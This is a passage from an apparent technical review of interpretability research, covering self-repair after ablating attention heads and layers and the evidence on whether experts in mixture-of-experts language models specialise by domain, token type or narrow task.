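Self-repair is a change in other units' activity that makes up for a removed unit within the same forward pass. The first clear example was the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the name when the regular name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

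McGrath and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts and replacing the output of one whole attention layer at a time. For the model's top-ranked token, they compared the layer's direct effect on the score, as in direct logit attribution, with its total effect, which is how far the score falls when all later components can change in response. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the removal also deprives later layers of information. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more than it had before. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, such changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. The model had trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the effect in this model.

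The restored score came from two sources, only one of which substitutes for the missing layer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a very small model in which a unit contributes $x$ to the output and later parts respond to it. Suppose $x$ is normally 2.

| What later parts do | Output of the intact model | Output without the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the unit's contribution | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
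| Replace the contribution if it is missing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Ablating a unit can have no effect because later layers were already cancelling its contribution, so it never influenced the output. Ablation can also have no effect when the unit produced all of the output, if another unit takes over once it is removed. The real model showed some of both. Late feed-forward networks partly cancelled what attention layers had added, and cancelled less when an attention layer was ablated. For ablations in earlier layers, much of the restoration came from other attention layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from reduced cancelling.

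Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 points and the score falls by only 0.2 when they remove it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 points. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no standard rate can be used to correct an ablation result.

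Some of this repair involves no other unit taking over anything. The rescaling of the final vector, called layer normalization, divides it by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other unit responds, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

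Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the removal makes $S$ 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21 because the rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. The rescaling also explains how zero ablation could raise a score in Pythia-160M, since zeros shorten the vector most reliably. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

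Much of the remaining repair came from feed-forward neurons that normally lower the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. Often, a few neurons accounted for most of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron made up for 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens examined, which suggests that the head has no dedicated backup neurons.

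Backup heads are a better candidate for real substitutes, but their name is misleading. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2 small's backup heads also copy names on ordinary text with nothing removed. The backup heads also copied names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Both groups apparently respond to the same cue, and the heads in earlier layers usually act on it first. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many tasks work this way, with any of several heads able to do whatever part of the task remains. They don't think this applies to all heads, because other heads did not seem to compensate for removed previous-token or induction heads, though they call this evidence anecdotal. It fits the large losses that other researchers found when they removed all of a model's induction heads.

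Layers adjust to each other even in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions in which successive layers change the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing contribution, replacing some of it. This effect was strongest in early layers.

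Some apparent repair may therefore be a layer's ordinary response to its input. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that the replacement may have a separate cause. Also, GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, does not show the layer-by-layer correction.

### A null result in a model of cells

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells instead of text. Some biologists have read the attention patterns of such models as maps of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relations, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Kendiukhov then measured how well the model could identify the genes whose activity changes when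 experimenters suppress another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The intact model scored 0.704. Without the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads, it scored 0.704, 0.704, 0.703 and 0.701, and none of these differences was significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov also found that removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so the top-ranked heads do affect the model's output.

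Kendiukhov concludes that the information is spread redundantly over the network, but the result may have a simpler explanation. The intact model's score equals the one Kendiukhov reports for layer 13's attention patterns. If the ablated models were also scored on that layer, removing anything that acts after those patterns are computed could not have changed the score. Removing every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, did leave it at exactly 0.704. The attention that best matches the database is also concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads come from early layers too, which could explain why removing random heads did more harm. The experiment would then show only that the top-ranked heads act too late to influence this measure.

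### Four readings of a small effect

If removing a head changes little, the head may be idle, another head may duplicate it, other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss, or the test may not have required what it does. Other measurements can often distinguish these cases.

| Reading | Contribution in the intact model | Other units after the removal | Removal together with likely substitutes | Counts against the head as a specialist? |
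|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Negligible on all kinds of text | Unchanged | Little effect | Yes |
| Duplicate | Clear | Unchanged | Large effect | No |
| Active compensation | Clear | Some change their output | Large effect | No |
| Job not called for | Clear, but only on other text | Unchanged | Little effect on this test | No |

A head fails the requirement of causal contribution only if it is idle or if later parts always cancel its output completely. The cancelling that McGrath and colleagues observed was partial. Having a substitute doesn't disqualify a head, but it makes it harder to say how much the head matters on its own. Kadem and Zheng point out that if the effect of removing one unit depends on whether another is present, importance belongs to the interaction between them.

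A removal test is especially likely to miss what a good specialist does, because few tokens call for it. Suppose a head matters for only 1% of tokens, but removing it increases the model's loss on those tokens by 2 nats, which makes the correct token more than seven times less probable. The average loss over all tokens rises by just 0.02 nats, which is easy to overlook. Rushing and Nanda therefore often looked only at the 2% of tokens on which a head contributed most. This risks selecting the cases in which the head looks best, so a fair test would choose the tokens on one set of texts and measure the effect on another.

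Idleness is the hardest interpretation to establish because it is a claim about every kind of text. A head that contributes almost nothing directly to the scores may still affect them through later layers. Among the cases here, the sink heads of Gemma-3-4B come closest to being idle. Removing many of them together barely affected results on eight tests, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text by about a tenth, so at least some of them had an effect.

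## Finding out which tokens and subjects reach an expert

An expert runs only on the tokens that the router sends to it, so researchers can learn something about it by recording the router's choices, without ablating anything. Most published claims that experts do or do not specialize rest on such records. Some of the disagreement arises because "specialized" can refer to types of token, such as verbs or numbers, or to subject domains, such as law or code.

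### Counting the router's choices

To analyse routing, researchers run a model on a large collection of labelled text and count how often the router picks each expert for each type of token and each domain. If a layer has $N$ experts and the router picks $k$ of them per token, the average expert receives $k/N$ of all tokens. This base rate is 12.5% for OLMoE (8 of 64 experts) and 25% for Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8). *OLMoE* (2024), which describes the openly released model of the same name, marks the base rate in its plots. An expert's own average over all text is a useful second baseline, because an expert can exceed $k/N$ in every domain even if the router picks it equally often in all of them.

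Domains also differ in vocabulary, so an expert that receives certain tokens more often can appear to specialize in a domain. In an example with invented numbers, researchers record how often the router in a layer like OLMoE's picks one expert for 1,000 biology tokens and 1,000 history tokens.

| Type of token | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|
| Word endings, such as "-osis" and "-ation" | 240 of 300 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
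| All other tokens | 70 of 700 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| All tokens | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) |

This expert specializes in word endings. The bottom row makes biology look like its specialty because the expert receives biology tokens at about two and a half times the base rate of 12.5%, and history tokens at close to the base rate. But within each type of token, the rates are the same in both domains. The overall rates differ because the biology text contains six times as many word endings. If the expert specialized in biology, it would receive the same tokens at a higher rate in biology text than in history text.

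Domain labels are also coarse. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) points out that a label applies to a whole corpus, while the router chooses experts for each token. Every token in a biology textbook is therefore labelled as biology, even common words like "the".

### Early results

*ST-MoE* (2022) looked for specialized experts in a model trained on many languages. In the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, some experts mostly received numbers, others proper names, and others conjunctions and articles. There was no sign that experts specialized by language. English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens went to the same experts, and one expert received both "for" and its French equivalent "pour". The paper lists tokens only from selected experts, which shows that specialized experts exist but not how common they are.

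*ST-MoE* also raises the question of how much learned routing matters. Some models assign each token to an expert by a fixed random rule, and they perform competitively with models that learn their routing. An expert in such a model receives only certain tokens, but this strong preference is meaningless because the assignment is random.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the developers' paper on Mixtral-8x7B, tested directly whether the model's experts specialize by domain. It counted which experts the router selected in the first, middle and last layers on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It found no obvious pattern by topic, which it describes as surprising. Only a set of mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. Consecutive tokens, however, often went to the same expert, and in higher layers they did so much more often than chance would predict. As a result,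 1,000 consecutive tokens from one document are weaker evidence than 1,000 tokens from different documents.

In the same year, Xue and colleagues reported that routing in their OpenMoE models depended mainly on the token's identity and hardly at all on its context. The assignments of tokens to experts formed early in training and then changed little. Together, the three studies suggested that experts specialize in token types and that their apparent preferences for domains mostly reflect differences in vocabulary.

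### More and smaller experts

Reports on other models described experts with clear domain preferences. The DeepSeekMoE design, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, has many small experts and a few shared ones that process every token. The shared experts are meant to store common knowledge so that the others can specialize. OLMoE also has many small experts, but none are shared.

A Mixtral expert has about 176 million parameters, while an OLMoE expert has about 6 million. A Mixtral layer uses 2 of its 8 experts for each token, which allows only 28 combinations. An OLMoE layer allows more than 4 billion, which leaves far more room for fine distinctions. OLMoE's experts also began with random parameters, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think Mixtral's probably began as copies of a single trained feed-forward network. Experts that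 start out identical may never diverge much.

Even in OLMoE, the experts' preferences partly reflect vocabulary. According to *OLMoE*, the router sends many tokens to a given expert either almost always or almost never, especially in text from GitHub and arXiv. GitHub text is largely code and arXiv papers are full of formulas, so their tokens differ most from those of ordinary prose.

Later studies have not settled whether experts specialise by domain. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that such experts exist. It also reports that steering models towards these experts gave good results both inside and outside the target domain, so better use of domain knowledge may not fully explain those results. By contrast, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tabulated routing over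 the parts of the Pile and found that each part contributed to the experts' tokens roughly in proportion to its size.

Developers can also build domain experts deliberately, but the router may not send each domain's tokens to the matching expert. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trained several models on different domains, used their feed-forward networks as the experts of a new model, and averaged their attention parameters. It then had to train the router to use these experts. With load balancing, the code expert dominated on code, but without it the mathematics expert dominated in every domain.

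### The geometry argument

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing reflects how a model represents text and need not correspond to anything people would call expertise. Their starting point is that the router's scores are just the product of a matrix $P$ and the token's vector $h$. For any two tokens,

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the two vectors are close together, the two sets of scores must be close too. This bound is very loose, so the researchers proved a tighter one based on the directions in which the vectors of real tokens vary most. They then compared pairs of tokens in five models. Tokens with similar vectors always had similar scores, while tokens with different vectors sometimes had similar scores and sometimes not.

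The toy router with four experts behaves the same way. It sends a token at $(1, 2)$ to experts 1 and 3. A token at $(0.5, 8)$ is far from that one, but its scores are 8, 0.25, 0.5 and −7.5, so it goes to the same two experts.

Domain preferences appear because earlier layers have already encoded much of what distinguishes mathematics from other text by the time a token reaches the router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick averaged the token vectors in each of 100 sequences of general web text and 100 of mathematical text. Sequences with similar averages used similar experts, and sequences from the same collection were more alike than sequences from different ones.

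It also predicts that context matters more in later layers. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but later layers used increasingly different ones. This contradicts the OpenMoE finding, which the researchers attribute to insufficient training.

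The mathematics is sound, but the bound applies only to the scores. The selection can still change abruptly when two experts score nearly the same. The bound also holds for any matrix, including a random one, so it can't be used to measure how much a trained router has learned. A preference is also no less real if it can be traced back to earlier layers. A brain area that responds to faces also depends on input from earlier areas.

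The paper's experiments on interpreting routing give stronger evidence against the idea of domain experts. In one, the researchers recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems in mathematics. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the load. When different models solved the same problem, the sets for their solutions overlapped by about 60%, which is the overlap between two sets of 20 experts that share 15. Two solutions by the same model to different problems overlapped about as much, so a model's way of writing evidently affected routing as strongly as the problem did. All the texts were mathematical, though, so the experiment did not test whether routing differs between domains.

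Another experiment shows that recording routing only on prompts can be misleading. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts. In the last two layers, the researchers then kept only the 12 experts per layer that were busiest on a single hand-written paragraph, and the model's loss on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10%. But the loss rose substantially once the texts included the model's answers, so the missing experts did matter. The researchers suspect that the late layers are preparing the opening of the model's reply, which is the same for every prompt.

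Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain how a router and its experts come to match. The router's score for expert $i$ is $r_i \cdot x$, where $r_i$ is the router's vector for that expert and $x$ is the token's vector. The expert's neurons begin with similar products, $w \cdot x$. Calculus then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\, x$$

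where $L$ is the model's prediction loss and $\gamma_i$ and $\delta$ are ordinary numbers. When a token reaches an expert, training therefore moves both the router's vector and the expert's input weights along the direction of $x$. When a token doesn't reach the expert, the prediction loss changes neither. Over time, both become weighted sums of the same tokens.

If this is right, an expert should respond more strongly to tokens for which the router gives it a higher score. Ahrac and colleagues confirmed this in OLMoE and two other models, using the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. They also removed the part of the experts' input along the router's vector, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. The experts evidently use the information that determines their selection.

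The researchers also trained a model whose router has no learned parameters. The router keeps a running average of the vectors each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to the token's vector, with an adjustment to keep the load even. The model's perplexity was only slightly higher than with a learned router. Grouping similar vectors therefore seems to account for much of what routers do, though the groups need not match any subject people would recognize.

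### Load balancing in small batches

Load balancing can discourage experts from specializing in domains, even when dividing tokens by domain would balance the load perfectly over all the training data. Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. Half the training data is law and half is code, and in both domains half the tokens are grammatical words. The table gives the squared coefficient of variation, the penalty Shazeer and colleagues used, for two ways of dividing the tokens between the experts.

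| Batch | Law to one expert, code to the other | Grammatical words to one expert, the rest to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Law only | 1 | 0 |
| Code only | 1 | 0 |
| Half law, half code | 0 | 0 |

Both divisions give each expert half of all tokens in the long run. But if training calculates the penalty for each small batch, it penalizes the division by domain whenever a batch contains mostly one domain. It never penalizes the division by token type, because every batch contains both types.

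*ST-MoE* attributes its lack of language experts to load balancing. The training procedure balanced tokens across experts within groups that usually contained 2 to 4 sequences, each in a single language, so every expert had to handle every language. The researchers also tried balancing over all groups together, but this usually balanced the load less well and made the model worse.

According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that models lost all visible specialization when the penalty applied to small batches instead of large, varied ones. The models then used the same experts for different topics. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical explanation, in which each token's vector is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all tokens in a batch share and a part $\xi_i$ of its own. The scores are then

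$$P h_i = P\mu + P\xi_i$$

If $P\mu$ favoured some experts, it would raise their scores for every token in the batch, and the load would be uneven. Minimizing the penalty therefore pushes the entries of $P\mu$ towards being equal, and adding the same amount to every expert's score does not affect which experts are selected. In a batch of legal text, $\mu$ would include whatever marks the text as legal, so the router would learn to ignore the information needed to route tokens to a law expert.

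Their proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes that scores are small, and they did not train models to test it. They found that the router of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, suppresses the direction that tokens share, while the router of Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without one, does not. But the two models also used different training algorithms. According to Lasy and colleagues, OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, enough to include many domains. The explanation may therefore apply poorly to OLMoE, unless the penalty was calculated over small portions of each batch.

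Ahrac and colleagues trained two models on 50 billion tokens each to test how a balancing penalty affects the router. Both models had about a billion parameters and 64 routed experts per layer. One used a standard penalty, and the other balanced the load by adjusting a separate bias for each expert, which leaves the router's vectors alone. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between the router's vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. The researchers conclude that the penalty reduces specialization because it pulls the vectors for all experts towards every token.

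This is weaker evidence than it seems, because router vectors can become much more alike without any change in routing. For example, the router vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a similarity of 0. Adding $(3, 3)$ to both gives $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, which have a similarity of 0.96. A token at $(1, 2)$ scores 1 and 2 with the first pair and 10 and 11 with the second. The scores differ by 1 in both cases, so the experts get the same weights. The model with the penalty also had another on the size of the scores, so the balancing rule wasn't the only difference.

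### The same experts in every domain

Some studies report a small group of experts that dominates regardless of domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this group a standing committee in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the 57 MMLU exam subjects into nine domains and averaged the routing weights in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they identified the experts that ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, then kept those with the best combination of high and stable ranks.

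Each committee had one to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, although that model also has shared experts to handle common knowledge. In OLMoE, no committee received more than 44%. The committees tended to receive words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" in several domains, while technical terms went to many different experts.

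However, by default the researchers recorded only the routing at the last token of each question. Exam prompts often end in the same way whatever the subject, such as with "Answer:", and according to the geometry argument, the same token in similar contexts will reach the same experts. Load balancing should also make it very unlikely that four experts receive 70% of the weight over *all* tokens. The committees may therefore specialize in the endings of multiple-choice questions.

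To check whether the format was responsible, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists the members on both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 members on web text also belong to the same layer's exam committee. Chance alone would produce about one such match, so a few experts do seem to be prominent on very different texts.

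### Several unrelated uses for one expert

Lasy and colleagues offer another reason why researchers have struggled to match experts with domains. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to serve several. An expert might serve related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which would make it a medical expert. Or it might serve ones with nothing in common, which Lasy and colleagues call superposed specialization.

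To find out, the researchers used features from sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions that Kissane and colleagues applied to attention heads. For each expert in a layer of OLMoE and of gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, whereas the researchers expected a domain expert's features to fall into one. For example, one expert was active on both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

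Twenty features assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size would fall into about 16.6 of them on average, so the experts are more coherent than chance. But real clusters differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance, so comparing the experts with 16.6 overstates their coherence. Requiring all of a domain expert's features to fall into one cluster is also too strict, since anatomy and medical procedures could easily belong to separate clusters. The results are good evidence against experts with a single narrow topic, and somewhat weaker evidence against experts with a broad domain.

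Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. One is load balancing in small batches, as described above. The other is that two topics that often occur together would interfere with each other inside an expert, while topics such as spices and preprocessor directives rarely occur together.

They also tested whether such collections of features make better descriptions of experts. A language model read a description and judged whether highlighted tokens in new passages had gone to that expert. The researchers scored these judgements with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the expert's passages and wrongly includes few others. Always answering yes would have scored 0.26.

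| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on the expert's features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on the expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.35, and those based on its most frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens scored 0.42. Token identity therefore predicts some of the routing, and including one neighbouring token improves the prediction. But a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained.

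This account could also reconcile some of the conflicting reports about domains. Spanish may make up a much larger share of an expert's input than of the text overall, yet still be a minority of that input. Such an expert would count as a Spanish expert in a study that looks only for one, but not in a study of everything the expert processes.

### Domain experts and driver experts

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to connect routing with its effects. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE as the models labelled emotions in lines from a television series, answered MMLU questions and solved school mathematics problems. They call an expert a "domain expert" if the router prefers it for one of these tasks, and a "driver expert" if its routing score has a large effect on the model's output.

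Most experts were neither, but the measure of domain preference is hard to interpret. It multiplies how often the router selects an expert by how certain the selection is, so a high value should indicate a specialist, but the paper treats unusually low values as evidence of specialization. The tasks also differ in both subject and format, and MMLU alone covers 57 subjects.

To find driver experts, Hu and colleagues changed an expert's routing score slightly and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Driver experts handled the largest share of tokens in the middle layers. They tended to receive words that specify an operation, such as "sum" and "minimum", in the mathematics problems, and words such as "how" and "because" in MMLU. Reducing the driver experts' scores lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy in mathematics from 84.6% to 75.8%, while reducing the domain experts' scores lowered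 it to 81.3%.

The experts that matter most are therefore not necessarily those with the clearest domain preference. But the results include no comparison with randomly chosen experts, and one set of figures looks wrong. In each of the three models, raising the scores of domain experts gave exactly the same accuracy in mathematics as raising the scores of driver experts, although lowering them gave different results. Changing one expert's score also changes the weights of the others and can push one of them out of the selection, so the effect is not due to that expert alone.

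Routing records describe an expert's input, not its output. Two experts could receive the same tokens and write opposite things to the residual stream. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure separately which text an expert receives and which concepts it promotes. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that different domains use largely different neurons inside the experts they share, so routing two domains to the same expert doesn't mean that it does the same work for both.

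The same limitation applies to evidence against specialists. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing. The expert for spices and preprocessor directives seems to have two unrelated jobs, but it would have only one if, for example, both kinds of text came in lists and the expert helped to predict the next item. We can't tell which is true from the expert's input alone.

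## Finding out what an expert contributes

Researchers can find out what an expert does with the tokens it receives by examining what it writes to the residual stream, or by removing it and testing what the model can no longer do. Herbst and colleagues used the first method and concluded that experts specialize in small, concrete tasks, such as closing brackets in formulas, and not in broad subjects or types of token. Most removal experiments aim to make models smaller, but they also show how much a model depends on particular experts.

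### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues started with neurons, because an expert made up of polysemantic neurons would be hard to describe as a whole. They chose 58 concepts that a program can mark in text, including verbs, loops in code, capitalized words, and LaTeX superscripts. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize it from the activity of $k$ neurons, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64. If a probe does well with one neuron, the network has a neuron for that concept, but if it needs dozens, the concept is spread over many neurons.

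The study covered six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, which have a single feed-forward network per layer. The researchers trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept. In the mixture-of-experts models, a probe using one neuron often did almost as well as one using 64, while in the dense models it usually did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also outperformed a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128), than in Mixtral (2 of 8).

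Reporting only the best result favours models with many experts. The best probe on the dense 7-billion-parameter model is chosen from 32, one per layer. In Mixtral it is chosen from 256, in OLMoE from 1,024, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 6,144. Even if neurons were equally specialized in all four models, the model with the most candidates would tend to have the highest best score.

The probes on an expert also used only tokens routed to that expert, which may have raised their scores. The researchers balanced the samples before this filtering, so an expert could end up with mostly positive examples. If 90% of its tokens were verbs, a probe that always predicted "verb" would have an F1 score of 0.95. The experiment is good evidence that mixture-of-experts models have a clean neuron somewhere for most of these concepts, but weaker evidence that their typical neuron is cleaner.

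### Labels for whole experts

An expert can write almost nothing even when the router selects it. Herbst and colleagues therefore measured an expert's contribution at a token as

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

which is the length of the vector that it adds to the stream. In the toy layer with four experts, this is 2.92 for expert 1 and 0.76 for expert 3. As with heads, length is only a rough guide to importance.

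The researchers split about 2 million tokens of varied text into 32-token snippets and, for each expert, kept the 40 snippets where its contribution peaked highest. A language model read 20 of these, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most at those peaks, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second language model received the label, 10 of the unused snippets, and 10 snippets from other experts in the same layer, and judged which snippets matched the label. The researchers repeated this for all the experts in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for always answering yes.

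In the five failures they analysed, the label writer had usually focused on a few striking examples. It described one OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement, such as "defeat", after words like "can" and "to". The expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "call" and "raise", so the label matched only one of the ten test snippets and scored 0.18. A broader label would probably have scored higher, so a low score doesn't mean that an expert has no recognizable function.

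But a high score doesn't mean that the label covers most of what an expert does. The label and its test both come from the 40 snippets taken from the expert's peaks, which are less than 0.1% of those the researchers searched. The average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens, so an expert could close brackets at its peaks and do several other things the rest of the time.

To test whether experts affect predictions as their labels suggest, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 OLMoE experts at random, ten from each of three layers. For each expert, a language model used the expert's label to write 20 sentences with a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, whose score the expert should raise. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers used direct logit attribution to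 rank the experts in the layer by their contribution to the target's score. In most cases the chosen expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the chosen expert on sentences written for other experts.

A place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Only eight experts run in each OLMoE layer, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be among the top eight. The control result is also close to chance, since a router that picks 8 of 64 experts leaves out any given one 87.5% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the labels predict routing on new sentences, and the cases in which the expert came first suggest that the labels predict its output too. Herbst and colleagues call the evidence causal, but they did not change anything in the model, and in their impact statement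 they recommend checking labels with ablations.

### Broad subjects or narrow niches

Herbst and colleagues also compared what OLMoE's experts read with what they write, without relying on labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar rows in the unembedding matrix. With 10 clusters, the groups are very broad, while with 5,000 they can be as narrow as words about bees and honey. For each expert, they counted how often the tokens it received fell into each cluster, and did the same for the tokens it promoted. They then compared these proportions with the average for the layer, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

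$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the expert's proportion for cluster $c$, $Q(c)$ is the layer's, and $M(c)$ is their average. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer exactly and 1 if the two have no clusters in common.

Two of their examples illustrate their conclusion. An expert in layer 15 receives many kinds of token inside formulas, including variables, commands and punctuation, but mostly promotes closing braces. An expert in layer 14 receives common words such as "and" and "into" in text about role-playing games, and promotes terms such as "raid", "dungeon" and "Damage".

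| Expert | Input score, 10 clusters | Input score, 5,000 clusters | Output score, 10 clusters | Output score, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Both experts look unspecialized when judged by the tokens they receive, but highly specialized when judged by the tokens they promote, if the clusters are narrow enough. In OLMoE's late layers generally, output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues infer that late experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than broad domain specialists.

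When there are many clusters, an expert can score high by chance. Ten random tokens spread over 5,000 equally common clusters would score about 0.99, because so few tokens can't come close to matching the layer's proportions. The researchers therefore simulated an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average, and subtracted its score from the real expert's.

Even with this correction, scores should rise with the number of clusters, including for experts that specialize in a broad domain. Suppose a layer promotes tokens from two clusters equally often, and one expert promotes only tokens from the first. Its score is 0.31. If each cluster is split in two and the expert's tokens all fall in one of the four halves, its score rises to 0.55, though the expert hasn't changed. Splitting clusters can never lower the score. The clusters in the study were not exact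 subdivisions of each other, but the same tendency applies. The low scores with 10 clusters are therefore better evidence against specialization in broad domains than the high scores with 5,000.

A low coarse score and a high fine score would also fit an expert with several unrelated jobs. If an expert promoted both spice names and preprocessor directives, like the collections of topics that Lasy and colleagues found, its tokens would fall into a few narrow clusters that belong to different broad clusters. The input scores also count tokens without their context, so the LaTeX expert scores low although it is active mainly in formulas.

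The term "fine-grained task" also covers quite different things. The bracket expert performs an operation restricted to one kind of text, while the role-playing expert is close to a specialist in a very narrow subject. Herbst and colleagues also found experts for word endings and conjunctions, and one for patents and legal text that they say closely resembles a domain expert. These examples are good evidence that at least some experts do one recognizable kind of work when they are most active. It is still uncertain how typical these experts are and how much of their activity the labels explain.

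### What happens when an expert is missing

Removing an expert differs from removing an attention head because the router selects another expert to replace it. If expert 1 is missing from the toy layer, the token at (1, 2) goes to experts 3 and 2, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The effect of removing an expert therefore depends on how different its output is from what replaces it.

An expert's size is a poor guide to this difference. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with three equally weighted experts that each output a single number. Removing one divides its weight between the other two.

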